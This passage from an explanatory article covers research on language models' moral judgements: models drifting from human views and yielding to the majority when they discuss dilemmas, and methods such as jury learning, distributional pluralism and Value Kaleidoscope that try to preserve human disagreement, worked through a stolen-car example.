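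One of the nine results looks odd. According to the figures, people favoured pedestrians who were crossing legally, with an effect of about 0.35, while the models after discussion favoured jaywalkers, with an effect of about −0.64. The researchers may have coded this feature in the wrong direction. If so, the models were closer to people than the paper reports, both before and after discussion, but discussion still moved them away from people by the same amount.

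Models were also strongly swayed by the majority. The odds of a model changing its vote were 26.7 times as high if it started in the minority as if it started in the majority. Among Chen and colleagues' participants who saw how the forum had split, the odds of a judgement weakening were only about four times as high for minority judgements as for majority ones. This comparison is rough, because the people saw a percentage while the models received arguments.

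The study compares the models' joint decisions with the votes of individual people, because there is no record of what people would choose after discussing the same crashes. Human groups might move towards simple rules too. Todorov and colleagues acknowledge that the study doesn't show the models' joint decisions were morally worse.

Condorcet's theorem gives another reason not to expect much from a panel of models. It requires independent voters, but companies train their models on much of the same web. Five models may therefore share many errors, and neither a vote nor a debate will remove them.

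### Methods that keep disagreement

Some researchers want a model to preserve people's disagreements instead of settling them. To see how their methods differ, suppose a hundred people judge the man who took a car without asking to get a woman in labour to hospital. Twenty of them have had a car stolen.

| | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Have had a car stolen | 5 | 15 |
| Have not | 55 | 25 |
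| Everyone | 60 | 40 |

A majority vote gives "acceptable" and discards everything else in the table.

Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, records who gave each judgement and trains a model to predict how particular people would judge a new case. The developer then chooses the make-up of a jury, and the predicted votes of its members decide the case. A jury of twelve that mirrors this crowd would give the man about seven votes, so it would probably clear him. If six of the twelve have had a car stolen, he can expect between five and six votes, and the jury leans against him. Unlike an ordinary average, the method makes the choice of judges visible, but somebody still has to choose them. Developers might disagree about whether victims of theft understand the harm best or are too angry to be fair.

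Distributional pluralism, the approach behind Russo and colleagues' measure, aims for a model whose answers vary as people's do. Over a hundred runs, it would output "acceptable" about sixty times, matching the human split for a gap of zero. This is more useful to a researcher who wants to simulate a population than to the driver, who will probably ask once and has a 40 per cent chance of getting the minority's verdict with no sign that most people disagree.

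Value Kaleidoscope keeps the considerations behind the votes. For the stolen car, it might list the duty to help someone in danger, the value of the woman's safety and the owner's right to his property. This partly answers the complaint that a bare verdict is hard to challenge, because the owner can see whether the list includes his side. But the list doesn't settle how much each item should count, so people who accept the same list could still reach opposite verdicts.

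Russo and colleagues note that users often receive a single reply, which they suggest could combine several perspectives. The driver might read that most people would excuse him, but that most of those who have had a car stolen would not, and why. This would give him more to think about than a single verdict. But the model would have to get the proportions right, and on the most divided dilemmas the uncorrected models were wrong by about 30 percentage points.
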